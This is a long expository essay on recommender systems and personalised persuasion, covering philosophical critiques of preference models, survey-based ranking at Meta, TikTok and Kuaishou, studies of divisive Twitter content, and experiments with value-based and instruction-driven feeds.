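Personalisation can help only to the extent that different people respond best to different messages. Suppose that facts move half of an audience by 9 points and the other half by 8, while a personal story moves the same halves by 7 and 9. Sending everyone the facts produces an average shift of 8.5 points, and sending each half its better message raises this only to 9. If the software assigns people to the correct half 63% of the time, as with the estimates of extraversion, the average falls to about 8.4, which is worse than sending everyone the facts.

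Defenders of personalisation can reply that these experiments hardly tested personality. Most used demographic details or political opinions, which may be poor guides to how someone likes to be addressed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept that although they found no advantage, this doesn't prove that personalisation is ineffective, and that better models or methods may find one. The models in these experiments are also more than a year old. But anyone who claims that matching messages to personality is a powerful way to persuade people politically now needs to show a larger gain than simply telling a chatbot to use more facts produces.

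The experimental setting also favours information. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a conversation about politics, and most stayed longer than they had to. Someone scrolling past an advert gives it much less attention, so a picture or phrase that suits their personality might matter more, as it may have in the Facebook campaigns.

Chatbots might persuade people through the central route, by giving them good reasons, but people might also be impressed by the sheer number of claims. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new exam. Students the exam wouldn't affect found nine arguments more convincing than three even when the arguments were weak, while students it might affect found nine more convincing only when the arguments were strong. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found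 that researchers almost always measure whether people changed their minds, but rarely how they were persuaded. To find out, researchers could vary the number and quality of a chatbot's claims separately, then ask participants which claims they remembered and what they thought of them.

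## Reasons, values and relationships the models leave out

Four people open the same article about Parkinson's disease on a news app that none of them has used before. A woman has noticed a tremor in her hand and is frightened. A man whose mother has just been diagnosed thinks he ought to understand the disease. A student is curious about the brain. A nurse will meet a Parkinson's patient tomorrow. Each spends four minutes on the article and saves it.

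A click log would record the four saves identically. A reward learner would also make the same update for each reader. If its estimate for medical articles starts at 0.2, a save counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.25, the estimate rises to 0.4. A trait model might have learned from earlier readers that such articles attract anxious people, and it would then raise the nurse's neuroticism score as much as the frightened woman's.

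With more data, the app would soon be able to tell some of them apart. If it offers treatment guidelines and advice for carers, the nurse will probably open the guidelines and the son the advice, and an ordinary recommender could learn to predict both choices without representing the reasons for them. The frightened woman is a harder case because she may read about the worst outcomes until two in the morning, as the app predicted, and wish the next day that it had shown her something else.

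Some criticisms of these models are empirical, so better evidence could confirm or refute them. Others are moral and would apply even to a model that predicted every click.

### Acting from duty

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means feeling worse because someone else is suffering, so helping also makes the helper feel better. Commitment means doing something because it seems right, even when another option would leave the person better off.

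Economists often use one ranking of options to describe both what a person will choose and what is good for them. Sen argued that the two rankings differ if people sometimes act from commitment. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says that economists also use this ranking to summarise what the person thinks should be done, and that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

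When critics object that a utility function leaves out duty, the usual reply is to add it. Suppose a son feels he ought to read an article about Parkinson's. Reading it is worth −3 to him because it upsets him, and watching football is worth 1. If doing his duty adds 5, the article's total is 2, and the formula correctly predicts that he will read it. But the 2 no longer measures how well off he is, since football would have left him better off by 4. Once duty is included, the function can predict what people choose, but it no longer supports the claim that their choices show what benefits them.

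Sen's argument rests on the empirical premise that people do act from commitment. Sceptics can say that the son reads to avoid feeling guilty, which would make his choice self-interested. Even so, the difference between his motive and the student's can matter for prediction. If his mother turns out to have been misdiagnosed, he may immediately stop reading about the disease, while the student's interest continues. A recommender that had stored both motives as a taste for neurology would be slow to adjust its recommendations for the son.

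### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the ability to have desires about one's own desires sets persons apart. The frightened woman wants to keep reading, but she also wants that desire not to control what she does. Frankfurt called this second desire a second-order volition. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug despite wanting not to act on his craving for it. He contrasted the addict with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

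According to a passage from Frankfurt's essay quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, people exercise free will when they bring the desires they act on into line with their second-order volitions, which are their wants about which desires should move them to act. A model that contains only the strength of each desire treats everyone as a wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone with no such volitions, because it leaves out whether people are glad to have acted on the desire that won.

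Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, are just more desires, so it isn't clear why they should have special authority. They can also come from shame or social pressure. A gay teenager in a hostile family may wish not to be attracted to men, and a recommender that helped him suppress the attraction would harm him. T. M. Scanlon distinguishes what makes people responsible for an action from what makes a desire fully their own. A woman who stays up because she is frightened may be responsible for staying up and still not regard the urge as part of who she is.

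The participants who gave up money to limit their own phone use showed that people have desires about their desires. Frankfurt's theory of the will doesn't answer the moral question of whether a company should act on these second-order desires. One possible answer is Ashton and Franklin's proposal to ask for consent before changing someone's tastes.

### Values and roles behind a preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. The ranking can mean that a person tends to choose the higher option, likes it more, or judges it better overall. People construct preferences from reasons, and those reasons involve richer concepts such as health, honesty or humour. Philosophers call these concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate.

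A system that knows only readers' preferences may extend them wrongly to new situations. For example, an article on claiming benefits for a disabled parent has little in common with anything the son has read, but someone who knew why he was reading would recommend it to him and not to the student.

Choices alone can't establish what a person is trying to do. In the logit formula, modellers often multiply each option's utility by a number, *β*, that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* and every utility change sign, the products stay the same, and so does every probability. The records therefore fit a person who usually gets what they want just as well as one who usually picks what they most dislike. The reason for rejecting the second description comes from general knowledge about people, not from their clicks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart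 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove the problem.

A single utility scale also implies that any two options can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. The person may think neither is better without thinking them equal. If they thought the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in the second country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Giving each option a single number can't represent that attitude. The researchers suggest instead modelling people as first evaluating the options by each value separately, then weighing the values against each other where they can, and then deciding.

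Relationships pose a similar problem. Someone who likes every photograph her brother posts may be greeting him and have no interest in photography. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that people often decide by asking what their role calls for, or by thinking as a member of a group. The paper accepts that a utility function can include roles and concern for others, but says the resulting explanations fit badly. They explain a sign of respect as something a person gives for the private reward of giving it.

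Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. In their view, a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person, and let the person's values develop without manipulation. By the same reasoning, a health recommender might follow the standards of a good medical librarian, who would ask what the reader needed an article for.

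Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject reward models altogether. In narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort, and a single score may be adequate. Their criticism therefore applies more to a feed that mixes news, friends and advertising than to a supermarket app. An engineer could fairly object that a value such as honesty is harder to count than clicks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that language models can supply approximate versions of such concepts, but say this still needs research. Whether the three-stage model predicts new choices better than a utility function is an empirical question, while the argument that systems ought to follow negotiated standards is a moral one.

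### When a score replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Value Capture* (2024) that people can adopt the software's simplified version of their values as their own, whereas these objections assume that people's values stay rich. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals.

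In Nguyen's definition, value capture begins when someone whose values are subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version "takes over", as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), and comes to dominate the person's decisions without being adjusted to their circumstances. For example, a person may join Twitter to meet people and end up pursuing likes and followers.

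A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier may aim for 10,000 steps a day, check after a few months whether it has helped, and drop the target if it hasn't. A captured person keeps pursuing the target even when the walking hurts their knees. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values in the old terms but use the metric for every decision.

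Nguyen argues that this does harm because people who adopt an institution's measure unaltered stop adjusting the value to suit themselves, so it tends to fit them less well. People find values that suit them by living by a goal for a while, noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored, and adjusting it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to advance up the standard scale of difficulty made him miserable. He enjoyed the sport again when he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them gracefully. An institution can't adjust its measure to one climber because it needs to count the same way for everybody.

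People choose to buy a Fitbit or use Duolingo because they expect the score to overcome their laziness, and it often does. Nguyen accepts that this can be worthwhile, and the argument doesn't depend on a loss of autonomy. The problem is that a standard measure may fit a person poorly, and agreeing to use it doesn't improve the fit.

The studies of posting only partly address how often likes replace people's values. They found that likes make people post slightly sooner, but didn't measure whether people had come to care about likes more than about their friends.

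Value capture can happen to groups too. Nguyen mentions newspapers that put page views ahead of their own sense of what is important. The same could happen to a recommender team that adopted return visits as a rough sign of value and then stopped checking whether they reflected it.

### Recommenders as traps

*Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) describes how such a change of target happened. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among American developers of music recommenders between 2011 and 2016. The chief scientist of a personalised radio company, whom he calls Mike, said his job was to make sure the music was "awesome". Mike said the service just played hits for people in their first week, because "I'm just trying to get you hooked."

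Researchers had earlier judged recommenders mainly by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had cut this error by 10%, but it never used the winning algorithm. The algorithm was unwieldy, and Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming films. Other research had found that people rated the same item differently on different days, and that beyond a certain point more accurate predictions didn't make users more satisfied.

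Developers had good reasons to look beyond ratings. They began to treat what Seaver calls captivation metrics, such as time spent and continued subscription, as signs of satisfaction. Engineers who wanted to help listeners could then agree on a target with managers who wanted to retain them. Huang (2024), reviewing Seaver's later book *Computing Taste*, stresses that the developers cared about users and also knew that their systems maximised engagement.

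Seaver compares recommender systems to animal traps. In 1900 the curator Otis Mason wrote that a trap reflects careful study of an animal's habits, since the animal has to set it off by its own movements. A recommender similarly depends on what users do for themselves. Seaver thinks people who argue about whether users are free or coerced overlook this, because a trap works through its prey's choices. Many critics of addictive design share the designers' view of people as bundles of habits, and object only that companies exploit those habits for the wrong ends.

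Comparing music recommenders to traps has a limit, because a trapped animal gains nothing while a listener may get years of good music. Seaver acknowledges that people enjoy being enchanted and that a trap can also provide the conditions in which something lives. The fieldwork is good evidence of how developers at that time thought about their work, but it wasn't designed to measure the systems' effects on listeners.

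### From prediction to control

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that competition pushes companies such as Google from observing people towards steering them. In her account, these companies collect more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, and use the surplus to sell predictions of what people will do. Advertisers pay more for reliable predictions, and the most reliable way to predict an action is to cause it. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, which led players to businesses that paid for the visits.

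Simulations by Carroll and colleagues show that part of this reasoning is coherent. In them, a recommender gained by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. But Zuboff's conclusion also requires steering to work well and to earn more than it costs. The personality-matched beauty adverts produced a few extra purchases, which are worth money to a retailer but fall far short of control over people's behaviour.

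The historian Keith Breckenridge (2020) credits Zuboff with many original insights, but says that her book's main hypotheses remain "at best, speculative". In the same year, the writer Cory Doctorow objected that Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk about their powers of persuasion too seriously, and argued that their real power comes from monopoly.

How far companies can steer people is an empirical question. Zuboff also objects on moral grounds that companies have no right to treat someone's future behaviour as a product, and this objection would stand even if they were bad at changing that behaviour.

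### Whether people come to resemble the model

Several of these arguments raise the worry that people may, over time, come to resemble a system's model of them, which would make the model seem to have been accurate from the start. The system can select only on what it measures, so it offers people more of that. They choose from what it offers, and their choices become the data for its next version.

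Better predictions don't show that people's tastes have moved towards a recommender's model, since the model may only have learned more about people or narrowed what they can choose. Suppose a reader who can choose freely spends half her reading time on medical science and half on essays about living with illness. Her app has no category for the essays and stops showing them, so her record becomes 100% science. If she then visits a library and still divides her time equally, the app has changed only her record. If she spends three quarters of her time there on science, her tastes have probably moved towards the model.

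A proper test would randomly assign people to recommenders that record different things, and run for months. Before and after, researchers would offer everyone the same wide range of options outside the app and ask for the reasons behind their choices. If the claim is right, each group's choices and reasons will move towards the categories its recommender uses, and some of the change will last after people stop using the recommender.

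Nguyen relies on evidence from a different setting. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools after the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, such as corporate law or serving poor communities. Afterward, most seemed to assume that they should attend the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions to improve the numbers used in the rankings, chiefly the entrance scores and grades of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

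This is good evidence that a measure can change what it measures. But the schools may have been responding to incentives, since they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. Some students also had a practical reason to care about the rankings, because employers did. And applicants could read the rankings, while a recommender's scores are usually hidden. People can adopt a visible number, such as a like count, as a goal, but a hidden score could affect them only through what the recommender shows them.

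Financial markets provide another case. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003) traced how traders on the Chicago options exchange began using the Black–Scholes pricing formula in the 1970s. Prices moved closer to the formula's predictions as traders used it, then moved away again after the crash of 1987.

Research on recommenders shows that recommendations can narrow people's behaviour, but narrower behaviour isn't evidence that their values have changed. Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learn from behaviour they have already influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike than it needed to be, although their tastes never changed. David Holtz and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on Spotify in which some people got personalised podcast recommendations and others got popular ones. The personalised group streamed about 29% more podcasts,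 and each person's listening was about 12% less diverse, but differences between people grew.

### The case for models that only predict

Defenders of simple models can appeal to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player makes shots as if calculating the angles, so a theory that assumes the player does calculate them may predict the shots well. In the same way, a film recommender doesn't need a theory of why someone likes westerns. Every model leaves things out, and one that included all of a person's reasons would be impossible to fit or check.

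This is a good reason to leave out anything that wouldn't change the decision. If the student and the nurse would both benefit from the same follow-up article, their different reasons don't matter. Another argument for simple models is that psychological detail often doesn't help. For example, Google's survey-based exercise messages did no better than random ones.

The defence is weaker when a company uses the model to choose what people see. Even if the model's predictions stay accurate under the new recommendations, the company needs a judgement about value to decide how to use them. Suppose the app correctly gives both the nurse and the frightened woman a 60% chance of opening an article about the final stages of Parkinson's. Ranking it equally high for both assumes that opening it is equally good for both, an assumption that more accurate predictions can't support.

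### Who decides what people really want

A company could try to infer people's deeper values and serve those. If a health article frightens a woman, the company might infer that she really wants peace of mind and hide the article from her. The company might be right, but she might also need the information to decide whether to see a doctor.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, show how hard it can be to identify a true preference from inconsistent choices. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the results don't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something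 unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, whatever time the snack would arrive. An analyst can explain this by hunger but still can't tell whether the worker really prefers an apple or a Mars bar.

Some mistakes are easier to identify than others. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has presumably made a mistake. Feeds have similar cases, such as when a user clicks on a headline for a recipe that the page doesn't contain. But most choices between videos can't be judged by an objective standard like this.

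Infante and colleagues point out that calling a choice a mistake makes it easier to accept someone else's correction. A parent who rations a two-year-old's chocolate is openly overruling a real wish, whereas a planner who says that people would have chosen differently with perfect self-control appears only to be helping them do what they want. The paper criticizes the idea of a purified preference but leaves open whether governments should be paternalistic. Defenders of purified preferences reply that they can estimate what someone would choose under better conditions without believing that a rational agent is hidden inside that person.

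Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). According to Collins in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could agree to for their mutual benefit. On this view, economists should value people's opportunities to get what they want to choose, even if their choices are inconsistent. A recommender that followed this principle would offer many options and make it easy to leave, without deciding which of a user's wishes are authentic.

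Another reason to follow people's choices is what Thoma (2020) calls epistemic humility, which here means not claiming to know other people's interests better than they do. But Thoma adds that humility is hard to practise when choices vary with circumstances that seem irrelevant. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar point with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The manager can't simply follow their preferences, because the display helps determine what they choose.

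A feed has to put some post first, so a platform can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't mean it should judge their deeper values. A librarian also has to put some books at the front, and can do so without forming a view of each visitor's character. The case for restraint is stronger when a company is paid for attention, because it would gain from deciding that its users' wish to spend less time on its product wasn't sincere.

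## Asking people what they want and ranking by the answer

Even if a company shouldn't guess at its users' deeper wishes, it can ask about them. Behaviour can mislead even in simple cases. For example, Meta says that Facebook users sometimes like a post and then tell the app they want to see fewer posts like it. Users wouldn't tolerate a question after every video, so platforms ask a few people about a few videos, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

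### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes these steps for short videos. Every day the app asks viewers in some randomly chosen sessions how well the video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the viewer will do. The system then gives a modest boost to videos the viewer would probably call a good match and moves probable mismatches down.

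TikTok's engineers publish the formula for their version. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, add the survey predictions to the value model:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + \text{other terms}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability that the viewer would give a particular answer, such as "I don't like it", and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on that answer. The other terms cover signals such as likes and follows. Suppose video A scores 0.60 on the other terms and video B scores 0.50, and the predicted probability of "I don't like it" is 30% for A and 10% for B. With a weight of −1 on that answer, B ranks higher, 0.40 to 0.30. With a weight of −0.4, A ranks higher, 0.48 to 0.46. The company chooses this weight, as it does the weights for likes and replies.

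The survey-trained model is more accurate than Facebook's old rule of thumb, but still often wrong. When the old rule identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the model. The model also identified 66.1% of the videos that people called a good match, up from 45.4%.

With survey training, engineers no longer assume they can decide in advance what a like or a finished video means, but they do assume that people who look alike in the data would give the same answer. The nurse and the frightened woman who both saved the article about Parkinson's disease might answer differently if asked, but the model would predict the same answer for both until the app had other data to distinguish them.

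### Few answers, and not from everyone

Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, offering the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers click on it less than 2% of the time. That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, or less than one every 25 days for someone who watches 400 videos a day.

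There are so few survey answers that they would have little effect on a model that learned from both answers and clicks in the ordinary way. Kuaishou's engineers therefore added a small set of parameters that only the survey answers can change. The main model uses the output of these parameters but can't overwrite them. A further training step pushes the main ranking to place videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying.

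The people who answer also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 keen users and 1,000 indifferent ones whether they are satisfied. Of the keen users, 10% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the indifferent users, 2% answer, and half of those are satisfied. The platform receives 120 answers, of which 75% are positive. If the silent users in each group felt the same as those who answered, the rate for all 2,000 people would be 65%. TikTok corrects for this with a second model that predicts how likely a person is to respond, and divides each answer by that probability. In this example, a keen user's answer would count for 10 people and an indifferent user's for 50, which brings the estimate back to 65%.

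The correction works only if the people who don't answer resemble those who do, once the model has allowed for everything it knows about them. If viewers disgusted by a video close the app instead of filling in the form, no weighting of the remaining answers will recover their opinion. The timing of the question can also add bias. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it learns little about videos that people swipe past at once.

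People can also say they want things they only wish they wanted. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman (2009) found that customers of an online DVD rental company kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they rented for fun. A feed that ranked by what people say they want in general might fill up with documentaries they never start. Asking about a video someone has just seen reduces this problem, because they have less to imagine. But a one-tap answer given between two clips may be as impulsive as the viewing was. A person can also be satisfied with each of forty videos and still wish they had stopped after ten.

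### Choosing the question

The wording of a survey question determines which preference the platform measures. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video matched the person's interests, another whether it had been worth their time, and the third how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. Answers about coming back correlated 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable.

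The team preferred the question about coming back because it best predicted whether people used the platform the next day. That is a sensible way to choose if the aim is retention. It is circular as a remedy for behavioural ranking, because the team still used behaviour to decide which answers to rely on. Someone who expects to return tomorrow but wishes they wouldn't can honestly answer "very likely".

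In live tests, people's answers and their activity improved together:

| Platform | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, two settings (Li and colleagues) | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53%; "Dissatisfied" −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | Videos called inappropriate −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

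These results suggest that a platform doesn't always have to choose between pleasing people and keeping them, but they may make the two goals look more compatible than they are. Meta says that every use of the model it deployed improved its main retention measure, and a survey term that pleased people but made them leave sooner would have been less likely to launch. On Facebook and Kuaishou, the survey used to judge the new ranking also resembled the one used to train it. Asking a different question a week later would be a stronger test of whether people were better off.

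### Twitter ranked by what people said they wanted

In all these systems, survey answers adjust a formula that still consists mostly of predicted behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, studied what would happen if the answers alone set the order. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users from a site that pays people for small online tasks. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these roughly twenty tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

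The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

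Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological list, but for political posts they preferred the chronological list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

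Ranking by what readers said they wanted made the feed less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from their political opponents. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. The study detected no improvement in readers' feelings about the two sides compared with the algorithm's feed.

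On Facebook, Agan and colleagues had found the reverse with race and religion. Engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group more than their stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side by considered choice as well as by reflex. If so, asking them to reflect on what they want won't produce a politically mixed feed for those who don't want one.

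This third feed was hypothetical. Nobody used it for a week, and it is unknown whether people would have. Its ten tweets came from a pool of about twenty, half of which Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. Even with this pool, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility to opponents without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

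Ranking posts by what people say they want avoids treating engagement as a sign of wanting. But it assumes that a good feed is a collection of posts that are each wanted, so it gives no reason to include a post that someone would rather not see but might be glad, as a voter, to have seen.

### Five feeds with goals that researchers chose

The tie-break introduced a goal that no participant had asked for, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) went much further in this direction. It tested five alternative ranking algorithms, three picked by judges from a competition and two added by the organisers. A browser extension applied them to volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the American presidential election. The sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds stayed as they were.

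| Algorithm | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which a party's supporters take an unexpected view |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value |
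| Add News | Inserts news on the user's topics from 95 credible sources of varied politics |

Taken together, the five algorithms lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in the US. Support for political violence, empathy, well-being and knowledge of the news didn't measurably change. With ten main outcomes, one modest result at the usual 5% threshold could be due to chance, though the estimated effects of all five algorithms were in the same direction.

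Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. So X's ranking apparently did not maximize the time these users spent on X. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Of the five algorithms, Add News reduced hostility the most but also worsened reported experience the most (by 0.068). The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility almost as much, without significantly harming people's experience. A platform could therefore probably avoid some of the conflict between civic aims and users' own satisfaction, but it can't assume that there is no conflict.

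These feeds account for the effect of one person's feed on other people, which clicks and satisfaction surveys do not. But they rely on researchers to judge what is good for society and on software to recognise it. In Diverse Approval, a language model guesses what Republicans and Democrats value, without any of them being asked.

### Sliders for nineteen values

Users could instead set the goals themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a list of 19 basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, among them caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o reads each post and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system multiplies and adds:

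$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\, v_k$$

If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 4. The model's ratings seem reasonable. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, they differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual human rater.

One experiment tested whether people could recognise the result. After filling in a questionnaire about their values, 141 Twitter users saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance (47.1%) with feeds ranked by "respect", meaning not upsetting others.

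In another experiment, 250 people moved the sliders themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. The feeds therefore responded to people's settings, but someone with complicated wishes would often be unable to tell whether the system had followed them.

People could also recognise the new feed without preferring it, and the experiments, which lasted a single session, didn't test whether they would keep choosing it. The new feed's order had almost no correlation with Twitter's (0.06), which the researchers take as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect what users value. But every post came from Twitter's own selection for that user, and any rule that ignored engagement might have reordered those posts about as much.

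The formula gives a post 0 for tolerance whether the post attacks tolerance or has nothing to do with it, so turning tolerance up won't push a bigoted post any lower than an unrelated one. Because the formula adds the ratings, a post that weakly expresses several favoured values can outrank one that strongly expresses a single value. Users can't set conditions with the sliders, such as showing caring only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the list may miss values specific to a culture, and that the system ignores who wrote a post. A woman who wants to see holiday photographs because her brother posted them has no slider for that.

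Value sliders let people state a general aim without waiting for the platform to infer it from clicks. They also require everyone to describe their aims in the same 19 words and to trust how a language model interprets those words.

### When the recommender learns from the correction

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also ask whether the engagement algorithm will learn to favour similar posts if people engage with the ones their values bring up. The Chinese platform's bedtime campaign suggests that it can, and that what it learns may be unwelcome. The platform gave each treated user at most one boosted video, roughly one in 400 of a day's recommendations. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treated group than in the control group.

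The rest of the feed also changed. Luo and colleagues found that celebrity videos made up a 1.5% larger share of recommendations during the campaign, and games a 3.9% larger share, although no reminder mentioned games. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live streams, which the video recommender doesn't select, showed no change. This pattern supports the theory that the software had learned something, though it is less clear what it learned. The theory also predicts the strongest response among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

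A survey term could have side effects of the same kind. When a platform boosts videos that people would call satisfying, it also collects new clicks and watch times on those videos, and the behavioural part of the formula learns from them. The boost may therefore teach the system about a taste that nobody intended it to serve. A one-week test like Kuaishou's is too short to show this, and usage data alone can't show whether users welcome the change. Luo and colleagues can't say whether any of the extra viewing was worth staying up for, because they didn't measure sleep or well-being.

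### Feeds and agents that take instructions

Written instructions can express much that sliders can't. The frightened woman could tell her news app to show her articles about new treatments for Parkinson's but, after ten at night, nothing about the final stages of the disease. That instruction contains a reason for reading, a condition and a wish about her own future behaviour. A language model can turn it into a test for each article and rank the feed by the results.

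Companies have begun to offer controls of this kind. In February 2026 Meta let users of Threads, its text-based social network, ask for more or less of a topic by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". The request changes their feed for three days. In *Bonsai* (2025), Omar El Malki and colleagues built a system that makes feeds from written descriptions and tried it with 15 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets people choose their own feed algorithms. Participants found new content and filtered out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic. They also had to put in more effort than they were used to, and wanted to see how the system chose posts before trusting it.

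Fifteen volunteers can show that people can use such a feed, but not that most would bother. Responses to other requests for input are discouraging, since MovieLens members ignored almost every prompt to guess their ratings and Kuaishou's viewers ignore almost all of its questionnaires. A person can write an instruction once and benefit for weeks, but it can go out of date without them noticing. The slider experiments also suggest that people may find it hard to check whether a feed is following a complicated request.

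Putting an instruction in plain words also doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting wishes a feed should follow. If the woman can cancel her instruction at midnight, it will fail on the nights she wrote it for. The phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were somewhat binding because changes took effect only the next day. A feed could use the same delay, provided she had asked for it.

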